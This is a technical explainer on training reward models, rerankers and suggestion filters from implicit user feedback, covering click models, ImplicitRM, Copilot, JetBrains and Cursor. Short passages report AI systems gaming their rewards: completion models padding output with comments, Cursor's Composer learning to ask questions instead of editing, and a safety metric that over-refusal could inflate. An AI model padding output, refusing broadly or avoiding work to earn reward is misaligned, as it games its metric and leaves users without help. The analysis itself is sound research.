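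Hager and colleagues proved in 2025 that similar documents can replace swaps. If a document at rank 1 has nearly the same features as another at rank 4, a relevance tower whose output changes smoothly must give them nearly the same γ. Δ₁ and Δ₄ then differ by at most 2L times the distance between the two sets of features, where L limits how steeply the tower's output can change. In their simulations, with a million search sessions and a ranker that never varied its order, two-tower models that used features recovered the true position effects. A model with a separate relevance value for every query–document pair failed until the researchers added random swaps.

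This condition is harder to meet in practice than in a simulation. The more features a model uses, the less likely two documents are to be close on all of them. A deep network can also give very different scores to near-identical documents. Each additional display detail multiplies the number of combinations that the data must connect through overlap. For example, five positions, three content types and two kinds of device make 30 combinations.

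### When a strong ranker distorts the training data

Earlier experiments found that the better a logging policy was at ranking, the worse the two-tower models trained on its clicks performed, which is worrying for companies that use these models. One explanation was that good rankers put relevant documents at the top, so position and relevance become too closely correlated to separate.

Hager and colleagues show that this correlation does no harm by itself. Given enough data, the logging policy does not affect what the model learns if the model is identifiable and can represent users' true click probabilities. The model is harmed when it makes systematic errors that correlate with where the ranker places items.

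At the optimum, the prediction errors at each rank average zero, with each document weighted by how often it appears there. Suppose the model has no feature for diagrams and so underestimates clicks on pages with good ones, while the old ranker had such a feature and put those pages first. The errors at rank 1 would then average above zero, and training would raise θ₁ until they cancelled. As a result, θ₁ would count clicks caused by the diagrams as an effect of position. If the old ranker had spread these pages evenly across the ranks, the same error would have affected every rank alike, and the estimated differences between ranks would have been more accurate.

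Simulations by Hager and colleagues support this account. They tested a linear model on nonlinear behavior and a model that lacked some of the ranker's features. In both cases, the estimates of position bias got worse as the logging policy became less random. The estimates were just as bad when the policy deliberately put the worst documents first, so the cause is systematic placement rather than good ranking.

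Part of the original finding was also an artefact of how earlier studies had simulated a strong ranker. They sorted documents by their expert labels, which gave the simulated ranker information that no model could get from the features. When Hager and colleagues instead used a ranker that had learned from the features, the effect became much smaller.

They first recommend fixing the model and checking whether its errors correlate with placement. If errors remain, engineers can weight each record by the inverse of its display propensity, the probability that the ranker would put that document at that rank. This weighting corrects for uneven placement, whereas the examination propensity used earlier corrects for uneven attention. In the simulations, the weighting removed the extra distortion from the logging policy but not the model's own error. It had no effect when the ranker always gave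 the same order, because there were no alternative placements to weight.

These recommendations can conflict because adding features reduces the model's errors but also reduces the overlap between ranks. Randomly varying the ranking helps with both problems, but makes the results somewhat worse for users.

A fitted score also doesn't indicate whether there was enough data to support it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, address this by predicting a range of plausible values for each relevance and position effect. They acknowledge that their training objective, taken literally, favors shrinking each range to a point, so they treat the ranges as a useful approximation of the uncertainty rather than an exact measure.

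### ImplicitRM: estimating preference and action separately

Chatbots usually show one answer, so there are no ranks to swap, and the main problem is that users can approve of an answer without doing anything that the log records. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for this case, using their four groups, which are defined by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user acted.

A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Two small networks read that list. One estimates Ŷ, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other estimates T̂, the probability that the user is in a position to give feedback. Each round of training then has four steps:

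1. Compute Ŷ and T̂ for every response in the batch.
2. Work out the probability that each response belongs to each group, given whether the user copied it. A copied response certainly belongs to "liked it and would act". An uncopied response is divided among the other three groups.
3. Treat these probabilities as fixed numbers, an operation called stop-gradient. Training can't then reduce the loss by adjusting the targets themselves.
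4. Update the two networks with separate cross-entropy losses. The target for Ŷ is the total probability of the two groups that liked the response, and the target for T̂ is the total for the two groups that would act.

For an uncopied response, the probabilities in the second step are, apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{disliked, would act:}&\quad \frac{(1-\hat Y)\,\hat T}{1-\hat Y\hat T}\\
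\text{liked, wouldn't act:}&\quad \frac{\hat Y(1-\hat T)}{1-\hat Y\hat T}\\
\text{disliked, wouldn't act:}&\quad \frac{(1-\hat Y)(1-\hat T)}{1-\hat Y\hat T}
\end{aligned}$$

With the figures from the earlier example, an uncopied factual answer has Ŷ = 0.6 and T̂ = 0.8, and the three probabilities are 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. The target for Ŷ is 0.23, so training lowers the estimate. An uncopied conversational reply with the same Ŷ but T̂ = 0.05 has a target of 0.59, so its estimate hardly changes. The naive method would use a target of 0 for both.

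Wang and colleagues prove that the loss for Ŷ is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption, because those probabilities come from Ŷ and T̂, which are still being trained. The log constrains only the product of Ŷ and T̂, so a copy rate of 48% fits 0.6 × 0.8 as well as 0.8 × 0.6. Exchanging Ŷ and T̂ everywhere also leaves the algorithm unchanged, so something outside the losses, such as the networks' starting values, has to determine which one represents preference. This resembles the two-tower problem, but here there is no swap experiment to resolve it.

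The tests used three public datasets with explicit ratings: HelpSteer (ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback (ratings by GPT-4), and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings of harmfulness). Wang and colleagues split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then simulated implicit feedback by hiding some of the positive labels. They kept the true labels for testing. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

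| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though its lead over the best competitor was much smaller than its lead over the naive method. Another method had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method was larger when fewer of the liked responses produced feedback. On UltraFeedback, the lead was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses produced feedback and 0.10 when 90% did.

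The simulation is a limited test of the method's idea. It made the chance of feedback depend on whether the user liked the response, and adjusted the share of visible positives by hiding or revealing them at random. This recreates silent approval, but not the contrast between factual answers that people copy and conversations that they don't. It also fits poorly with the method's derivation, which assumes that whether a user likes a given response is independent of whether they act on it.

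Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models with RLHF, using reward models trained on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF feedback. After 20 training steps, another language model judged whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test was 84% with the naive reward model, 91% with the best competing method and 93% with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 77%, 84% and 88%. ImplicitRM also had the highest share on a third test, StrongReject, and on all three tests with the smaller Qwen3 model.

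Better reward estimates thus led to better-trained models in this setting. But the feedback came from harm ratings, and the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, so a model could have scored higher by refusing more requests of every kind. A closer test for a reranker of code or chat replies would be to train it on real copy and accept events, then compare its scores with what the same users say they preferred.

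## Ranking candidates by predicted acceptance

The simplest way to use a fitted acceptance score is to stop training it and use it for best-of-n, showing the candidate with the highest predicted acceptance. If the best candidate scores below a threshold, the system shows nothing. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, the editor would show none of three completions with predictions of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The method is easy to try and to undo because the model that generates the candidates never changes.

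### How many candidates to generate

Each extra candidate helps less than the one before. If we measure a candidate by the fraction of the generator's possible outputs that it outscores, a single random candidate averages 0.50 and the best of n averages n/(n + 1). The average is 0.80 for the best of four candidates and 0.94 for the best of sixteen, so generating four times as many candidates raises it by only 0.14.

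Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use this scale to decide when to stop. Their method generates one batch and looks at its best candidate. If that candidate outscores a fraction u of possible outputs, m more candidates would improve on it by an average of

$$(1-u)-\frac{1-u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

The expected gain from four more candidates is 0.31 when u = 0.5, but only 0.02 when u = 0.9. The method generates a second batch only if the expected gain outweighs the extra computation and waiting time, which it predicts from how long the first batch took. In simulations, it matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with less computation and waiting time combined.

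These gains are in the score, and users benefit only if the generator produces a good candidate. If 10% of its outputs are good, a set of four includes a good one only 34% of the time, and even a perfect scorer fails on the rest. Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta found signs of this limit in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). Paid crowdworkers marked chatbot replies as satisfactory or not, and the researchers trained a scorer on these marks. Reranking with it raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 36.1% for one chatbot and from 49.3% to 53.7% for another. A method that used the same marks to steer the writing word by word reached 37.8% and 55.5%. The researchers suggest that it did better because reranking works only if the chatbot has already written a good candidate.

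### When every candidate is poor

Bradley–Terry scores can't support a "show nothing" rule. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting annotators reject every candidate. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so the probability of choosing candidate i from J candidates is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}$$

A positive score R means annotators would choose the candidate over rejection more than half the time. With a single candidate, the formula becomes σ(R), the same function an ordinary accept/reject classifier fits. Logs of single suggestions therefore include the "none of these" option that side-by-side comparisons usually lack.

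Generating more candidates can make this problem worse, since each one may be a poor answer that gets a high score by mistake. In Rho and Lee's experiments on film-review sentiment, the number of unacceptable answers that best-of-n let through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. Their alternative generates small batches and stops once a candidate scores above the threshold. A strict setting cut these failures by 70%, and a lenient setting made generation 22% faster.

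The threshold also depends on how engineers sample the training data. Because accepts are rare, engineers may want to balance them against rejects. Suppose developers accept 20% of suggestions, and engineers resample the log until half the records are accepts. The predicted odds of acceptance rise fourfold, so a suggestion with a true 20% chance scores 50%. The order of the candidates doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.25 now admits suggestions with a true chance of 8%. Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing for this reason.

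### The Copilot filter

Mozannar and colleagues (2024) used their log from 535 programmers to build a filter for Copilot. They would have liked to hide any suggestion that costs more time than it saves, but could barely predict how long programmers spend checking code, so they relied on predicted acceptance. The filter has two stages, because it can save computation only by deciding before Copilot generates anything:

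1. When the programmer pauses, one model predicts acceptance from the code and recent activity alone.
2. If that prediction is confident, meaning close to 0 or 1, the system acts on it. A low prediction means that Copilot generates nothing.
3. If the prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates a suggestion. Another model then predicts acceptance using the suggestion as well, and the system hides the suggestion if the prediction is too low.

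The researchers used separate validation data to choose thresholds that hid as many suggestions as possible, provided that programmers would have rejected more than a set share of the hidden suggestions, such as 95%.

On programmers absent from the training data, the model that used the suggestion was right 81.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 78.9% it would have scored by always predicting rejection. A more useful measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

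| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Code and recent activity, without the suggestion | 0.631 |
| Copilot's own confidence and the suggestion's length | 0.71 |
| Everything, for new programmers | 0.780 |
| Everything, for programmers in the training data | 0.795 |

Most of the model's ability to rank thus comes from two simple features of the suggestion. Training on just 1% of the training set was enough to reach an AUC of 0.69. When Mozannar and colleagues applied the model to the sessions from their earlier study of 21 programmers, many of the lowest-scoring suggestions were single punctuation marks or the ends of words, such as "agonal()" for "diagonal()". They suspect that programmers either didn't notice these suggestions or were already typing them.

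The researchers tested the whole filter by replaying old logs. It could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and Copilot could have skipped generating 12.9% of all suggestions. A version that ignored how many suggestions Copilot had to generate could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this more aggressive version would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. Even under their own assumptions, the rate would be only 38.0%. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that programmers accepted (8.7% of 529), leaving 179 accepted suggestions out of 471. The published formula reduces the 225 accepted suggestions by 4.6%, but it should subtract all 46, which are 4.6% of all suggestions and 20% of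 the accepted ones.

Under the corrected calculation, the filter would also hide a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted. The milder version would hide about 6% of them and raise the acceptance rate to 28.3%. These estimates assume that programmers would behave the same way with the filter on, which a replay can't test. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot, but Mozannar and colleagues note that only a user study could show whether filtering makes programmers more productive.

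### Filters in live use

Any filter that hides suggestions with a below-average chance of acceptance will raise the acceptance rate, even if developers end up with less useful code. JetBrains therefore also measures the ratio of completed code, the share of a developer's written characters that comes from completions.

JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter that has shipped in the company's editors since version 2024.1. It takes up 2.5 MB, runs on the developer's own computer and makes a prediction in one or two milliseconds. Training gives extra weight to explicit accepts and cancellations, and an accept counts for less the more the developer later edits the code. In A/B tests, the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the ratio of completed code stayed steady.

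The newer filter for JetBrains' cloud completions had less clear results. De Moor and colleagues report that it raised acceptance by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language, while the ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, but the groups had only 62 to 151 users each and the ratio fell in all three languages, so a real loss is plausible. Fixed rules added with the filter, such as hiding code that doesn't compile, probably account for some of the gain in acceptance.

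JetBrains separately tested a model that decides whether to request a completion at all. It blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but generations per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that developers changed how they used completion, which created more opportunities for it. A replay of old logs would not have shown this change. JetBrains also has to switch off its existing models to collect unbiased data for new ones. This noticeably harms the product, so the filter has had much less training data than the team would like.

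Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a larger improvement. Their filter uses only signals from the editor, such as typing speed and recent accepts, to decide whether to request a suggestion. After they introduced it, acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked 35.1% of requests.

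Blocking requests accounts for only part of the increase. Even if the filter had blocked 35.1% of requests without losing any accepts, acceptance would have reached only 18.4/0.649 = 28.4%. In an offline test, the filter blocked 41.6% of rejects and 3.5% of accepts, which implies a rate of about 27%. Accepts also rose from 18.4% to 22.2% of all requests, including blocked ones, which blocking alone can't cause. Developers may have become more receptive because the tool interrupted them less. But the study compared two periods without a control group and had only nine regular users, so practice with the tool or a change in their work could also be responsible.

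The most important input to this filter was the developer's recent acceptance ratio, so a developer who rejects several suggestions gets fewer of them and has fewer chances to show that they want help again. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions, which would let such a developer see and accept them.

Another option is to train the model that makes the suggestions to make fewer unwanted ones. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot feature that proposes edits elsewhere in a file. Early versions made too many suggestions because the training data had few examples in which the cursor should stay where it was. Adding such examples helped, but users still rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to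 where the developer's cursor went next and penalise unnecessary jumps. Rejections fell, and developers wrote more code with the feature.

### Why the top-scoring suggestion may be too short

Mozannar and colleagues suspected that ranking several candidates by predicted acceptance would favor short pieces of code, because the start of a suggestion is safer to accept than the whole. A filter for single suggestions largely avoids this problem.

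Suppose a function needs seven lines, and each line has an independent 90% chance of being what the developer wants. If the developer accepts only code that is entirely right, the first line has a 90% chance of acceptance and the whole function has a 48% chance (0.9⁷). The ranker therefore shows the first line, even though the whole function would yield an average of 3.3 accepted lines instead of 0.9. The system could offer the remaining lines one at a time, but the developer would then have to make seven decisions instead of one, and the system would count up to seven acceptances for the same code.

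To test their suspicion, the researchers trained a scorer on the text of Copilot's prompts and suggestions, without any information about the session. They applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, each with a description and a correct solution with a median length of seven lines. For each problem, the prompt contained the description and the first k lines of the solution, with k from 0 to 3. The candidates were the solution cut off after each token (a word or piece of a word). For the solution "return np.mean(x)", they would include "return" and the full line. Every candidate was the beginning of a correct solution, so the ideal choice was always the complete one.

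With only the description in the prompt, the top-scoring candidate was about equally likely to be any length. Once the prompt included some code, the top-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if its length had been random. For at least 40 problems, the top-scoring candidate was a single token.

Mozannar and colleagues call this "some evidence" of a bias and give two caveats. First, the scorer was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have tended to be short, though ranking by acceptance wouldn't correct that tendency. Second, the way the scorer represented text as numbers may have distorted its scores. Copilot also probably seldom showed code cut off at an arbitrary token, so many candidates may have been unlike anything in the training data. No programmers took part, so the experiment doesn't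 show whether people would have accepted the candidates the scorer rated highest.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first aimed to maximize Copilot's acceptance rate, but that focusing too much on this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. A newer completion model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

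### Best-of-n in Chai's chatbots

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested best-of-n on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. A language model with 6 billion parameters drafted four replies, and a much smaller scorer chose the one to send. The scorer learned from what users did after earlier replies, and the researchers compared several ways of labelling this behavior:

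- **Continuation:** a reply was good if the user sent at least K more messages. K = 2 worked best.
- **No retry:** a reply was good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it.
- **Stars:** a reply was good if the user gave it at least a set number of stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

The researchers then ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without a scorer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the scorer ten times larger added about five. The scorer lengthened conversations by nearly as much on a different chatbot built from the same base model, so a company may be able to replace its generator without immediately retraining the scorer.

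Larger values of n helped too. Compared with choosing from four replies, choosing from eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and choosing from sixteen by 13.6%. But in a separate test, an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. The team kept n at four to limit computing costs and delays.

The star labels were less useful. Scorers that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the scorers seem to have helped mainly by avoiding bad replies.

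A 30-day test with new users compared the other labels. The table gives relative changes from the chatbot without a scorer.

| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper is a rough draft, with placeholders where some numbers should be. Its abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its tables is 51%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the additional benefit of combining the labels is uncertain.

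Training on continuation alone produced much longer conversations but only half the retention gain of training on retries alone. One possible reason is that people sometimes keep typing to correct a confusing reply, which counts as a success under the continuation label. Pressing the regenerate button is a more direct complaint about the reply.

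## Setting the reward for accepted, rejected and withheld suggestions

Engineers build a filter by training a model to predict acceptance and then choosing a threshold for showing suggestions. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has no separate threshold and instead learns when to show a suggestion from the rewards for three outcomes: the user accepts it, the user rejects it, or the system shows nothing. The sizes of these rewards determine how often the system interrupts people.

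### The threshold rule

Suppose engineers want the system to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above some threshold t. They can set the reward at 1 − t for an accept, −t for a reject and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is then

$$p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t=p-t$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the policy with the highest average reward shows those suggestions and no others. If several candidates exceed the threshold, it shows the one with the highest p, because t is the same for all of them.

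The same reasoning works for any three numbers. If an accept earns a, a reject costs b and showing nothing earns s, the best policy shows a suggestion when pa − (1 − p)b > s, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{b+s}{a+b}$$

| Accept | Reject | Show nothing | Shows a suggestion when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (always) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

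The rewards in the first two rows would both work badly in a code editor, although they look like natural choices. With no penalty for a reject, withholding a suggestion never increases the policy's expected reward. With equal and opposite rewards for accepts and rejects, the policy withholds every suggestion that developers are more likely to reject than accept. That means withholding most suggestions when developers accept only a fifth to a third of what they see.

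The last row changes only the reward for showing nothing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a language model stop partway through its reasoning, uses such a reward to control how often the model stops. The reference model never stops early, so it gives stopping a probability of zero, which makes the usual KL penalty undefined. The paper therefore computes the penalty over the other choices only. A ranker that has always shown something would need a similar adjustment to learn to show nothing.

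*Learning When to Remember* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to give a coding agent a fix from an earlier problem. The reward is +1 for an accepted fix, +2 for a verified one, −1 for a rejected one and −4 for a false positive. Withholding a fix earns +0.5, but only when withholding it was correct. If a good fix earns both rewards and a bad one incurs both penalties, the system should offer a fix only when its chance of being good is above 65%. The threshold is high because a wrong fix can leave the code further from working, whereas an agent without a fix can still reason from the evidence it has. Rewarding correct withholding requires knowing what would have happened if the system had offered the fix. The experiments took this from replayed records, which a live editor doesn't have.

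The practical choice is a reward of zero for withholding a suggestion, though this can teach the model to withhold too often if the other rewards are badly set. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write.

Engineers must also decide what reward to give when a suggestion is ignored. Suppose developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time, dismiss it 10% of the time and type past it the other 80%, and the reward is 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. If ignored suggestions count as rejections, the expected reward is −0.15, and the policy learns to withhold suggestions of this kind. If ignored suggestions get zero, the expected reward is +0.05, and the policy learns to show them.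 The open version of Cursor's method that RLinf describes counts ignored suggestions as rejections.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had used the threshold rule to train Tab, the model behind its code suggestions. Jackson and colleagues wanted to show fewer distracting suggestions. They point out that a smarter model alone can't solve this, because the code sometimes contains too little information to predict what the user will do next.

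Cursor's team considered a separate filter like the one GitHub Copilot had in 2022, which hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Copilot's filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor's team preferred to train the Tab model itself, so that the decision to show a suggestion could use everything the model had already learned about code.

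Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a target of 25%: 0.75 for an accept, −0.25 for a reject and 0 for showing nothing. In the earlier example, where completions A, B and C have acceptance chances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, the expected rewards are 0.15, 0.05 and −0.15. The policy should show A, or B if A isn't available, but never C. The policy doesn't have to output these probabilities. They presume that the model forms some internal estimate of whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, but they leave that to training.

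The reward they actually use is more complicated, because it accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions. They don't give the formula, but the seven-line function from the previous section shows why the simple version needs correcting. Each line has a 90% chance of being right, so showing one line has an expected reward of 0.65. Showing all seven at once has a 48% chance of acceptance and an expected reward of 0.23. If the system offers the lines one at a time, and the developer fixes any wrong line before continuing, the expected total is 4.55, about 20 times the reward for showing the same function all at once.

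The method needs feedback on the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and describe the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from fewer rejections. Cursor doesn't report its original acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30%. For every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed, users would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. The new model would show 790, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487, a 30% drop in rejections.

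GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number of accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
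| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The April update made Copilot's suggestions more frequent and more acceptable. Developers then complained that there were too many, and the May update made the model offer them less readily. The May update's results look almost the same as Cursor's, yet GitHub's reinforcement learning for this feature took its reward from a language model that graded the suggestions, not from whether users accepted them. Any successful effort to show fewer unwanted suggestions should produce the pattern in Cursor's figures, so the pattern isn't evidence that user feedback makes a better reward than a grader.

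### What a rejected suggestion costs

Holding accepts steady while cutting rejects is worthwhile if rejects cost developers something. Mozannar and colleagues measure the cost in time, which also provides a principled way to choose t. Let V be the time a developer spends checking a suggestion and L the time they spend waiting for it. Let W be the time it takes to write the code after a reject, and E the time it takes to edit the code after an accept. If a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the code takes to write, the two options cost

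$$\text{show: } V+L+pE+(1-p)W\qquad\qquad\text{hide: } W$$

Showing the suggestion saves time if p(W − E) is greater than V + L. The threshold is therefore

$$P^{*}=\frac{V+L}{W-E}$$

The earlier study of 21 programmers, *Reading Between the Lines*, gives a rough estimate of the numerator. The average session lasted 12.2 minutes, of which programmers spent 22.4% checking suggestions and 4.2% waiting for them. They saw about 50 suggestions each, so they spent 3.3 seconds checking and 0.6 seconds waiting per suggestion, or about four seconds in total. Suppose the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand and an accepted suggestion needs four seconds of editing. P* is then 4/(20 − 4), or 0.25.

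In this example, an accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds overall and a rejected one wastes 4. Dividing both by 16 gives 0.75 and −0.25, the rewards in Cursor's illustration. The match depends on the invented writing and editing times, but a 25% threshold always implies that an accepted suggestion saves three times as much time as a rejected one wastes.

That ratio won't hold for every suggestion:

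| Suggestion | Check and wait | Write by hand | Edit after accepting | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of a line | 2 s | 6 s | 1 s | 0.40 |
| Short block | 4 s | 20 s | 4 s | 0.25 |
| Whole function | 10 s | 90 s | 20 s | 0.14 |

A closing bracket may take less time to type than to check. Its P* is then above 1, so the system should never show it, even if the developer would always accept it.

The choice of units also matters when the system has to pick between suggestions. Suppose the rest of the line has a 90% chance of acceptance and the whole function has a 40% chance. If each suggestion's reward uses its own threshold, the expected rewards are 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for the line and 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 for the function, so the policy shows the line. But showing the line saves an average of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 seconds, while showing the function saves 0.4 × 70 − 10 = 18 seconds. With a reward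 in seconds, the policy can correctly choose both whether to show a suggestion and which one to show.

These times are very hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time had an R² of only 0.13, not much better than always guessing the median, and they expect editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They propose a constant threshold no higher than the lowest plausible P*, so that the system hides only suggestions that would waste time. For the suggestions in the table, that threshold would be 0.14, but the system would still show many suggestions that waste time. A threshold of 0.25 would hide more of them, but it would also hide a function with a 20% chance of acceptance, which would have saved four seconds on average.

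The formula also leaves out some effects of rejected suggestions. A rejected suggestion can save time by giving the developer an idea, or break their concentration and lose them more time than they spent reading it. The four-second average also includes suggestions that programmers never read.

Horvitz used such a threshold in 1999, long before Copilot, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, an assistant that scanned emails and offered to open the user's calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the assistant acts and whether the user wants help. Let B be the benefit of acting over not acting when the user wants help, and C the harm of acting over not acting when they don't. The assistant should act if the probability that the user wants help is above C/(B + C). If missing a chance to help becomes worse, B rises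 and the threshold falls.

LookOut could also do something between acting and doing nothing, such as asking the user first. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. A less intrusive display reduces C, which justifies a lower threshold. A code editor could use one threshold for showing a full suggestion and a lower one for showing a small marker that the developer can expand.

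B and C also differ between people. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* describes a code-completion model that some users called too aggressive and others not bold enough, so the company let users choose the level of "aggression" in the editor's settings. This is close to letting each developer choose t, although the setting is also meant to suit different preferences for how much code the model attempts.

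### Paying for length

Cognition also decided against making acceptance rate its main goal, because a model that made only one obvious suggestion an hour would score well. The team kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to make each one contribute more code. It reports an average of 54% more characters per prediction with no change in the acceptance rate.

A reward proportional to accepted length favors longer suggestions, up to a point. Suppose each line has an independent 70% chance of being right, and developers accept a suggestion only if every line is right. A single line then yields an average of 0.70 accepted lines, three lines yield 3 × 0.7³ = 1.03, and seven yield only 0.58. The policy with the highest reward would show three lines, and developers would reject about two-thirds of its suggestions. This reward doesn't account for the time developers spend reading suggestions.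 Subtracting 0.1 for each line shown, whether or not the developer accepts, makes two lines the best choice, and developers would then accept about half of the suggestions.

A policy that also writes the candidates can make them longer without making them more useful. GitHub found that an early version of its completion model, after reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so it penalised unnecessary commentary. GitHub describes the training goals as quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't say that the original reward directly rewarded length, so padding can apparently earn reward even when length isn't a stated goal. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) adds a reward term that regulates the number of lines because extra lines can earn undeserved rewards. A reranker that only orders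 candidates can still learn to prefer padded ones.

GitHub's measure of accepted and retained characters avoids some of this, because developers may delete the padding. GitHub uses it, along with other measures, in A/B tests to decide whether to release a model. Using it as a training reward would be a harder test of the measure, because the model would be rewarded for unnecessary text that is harmless enough for developers to leave in place.

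### Crediting one item or the whole list

A search page or suggestion menu shows several candidates at once. The developer can reward each item according to whether the user accepts it, or give the whole list a single reward, such as 1 if the user found what they needed.

Scoring items separately encourages repetition. Suppose a developer types the name "average", and there is a 60% chance that they want the mean and a 40% chance that they want the median. The candidates are two versions of the mean and one of the median, and the menu has room for two. Scored separately, each version of the mean has a 60% chance of being acceptable, so both go on the menu, and the developer finds something useful 60% of the time. A reward for the whole menu favors including one of each, so that the developer always finds something useful.

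A list-level reward can also limit the length of the menu by subtracting a small penalty for each item. Without the penalty, training would encourage the policy to fill the screen. If a useful menu receives a reward of 1 and each item subtracts 0.05 for reading time, another item is worth adding only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

The drawback is that a single reward for the whole list doesn't show which items led to it. If the user accepts the second of five items, the update makes the whole arrangement more probable, including the four items they didn't want. Useful items appear in successful arrangements more often than useless ones, but it takes a lot of data for the difference to become clear.

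In *Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels*, Xu, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained four reinforcement-learning rankers with a single reward for each list and compared them with rankers trained on a relevance label for every document. The label-trained rankers scored higher on both of the public search datasets tested. The gap was small on Yahoo's data, where the best list-reward ranker had an nDCG@10 of 0.725 and the best label-trained one had 0.742. On Microsoft's data, the best scores were 0.257 and 0.421.

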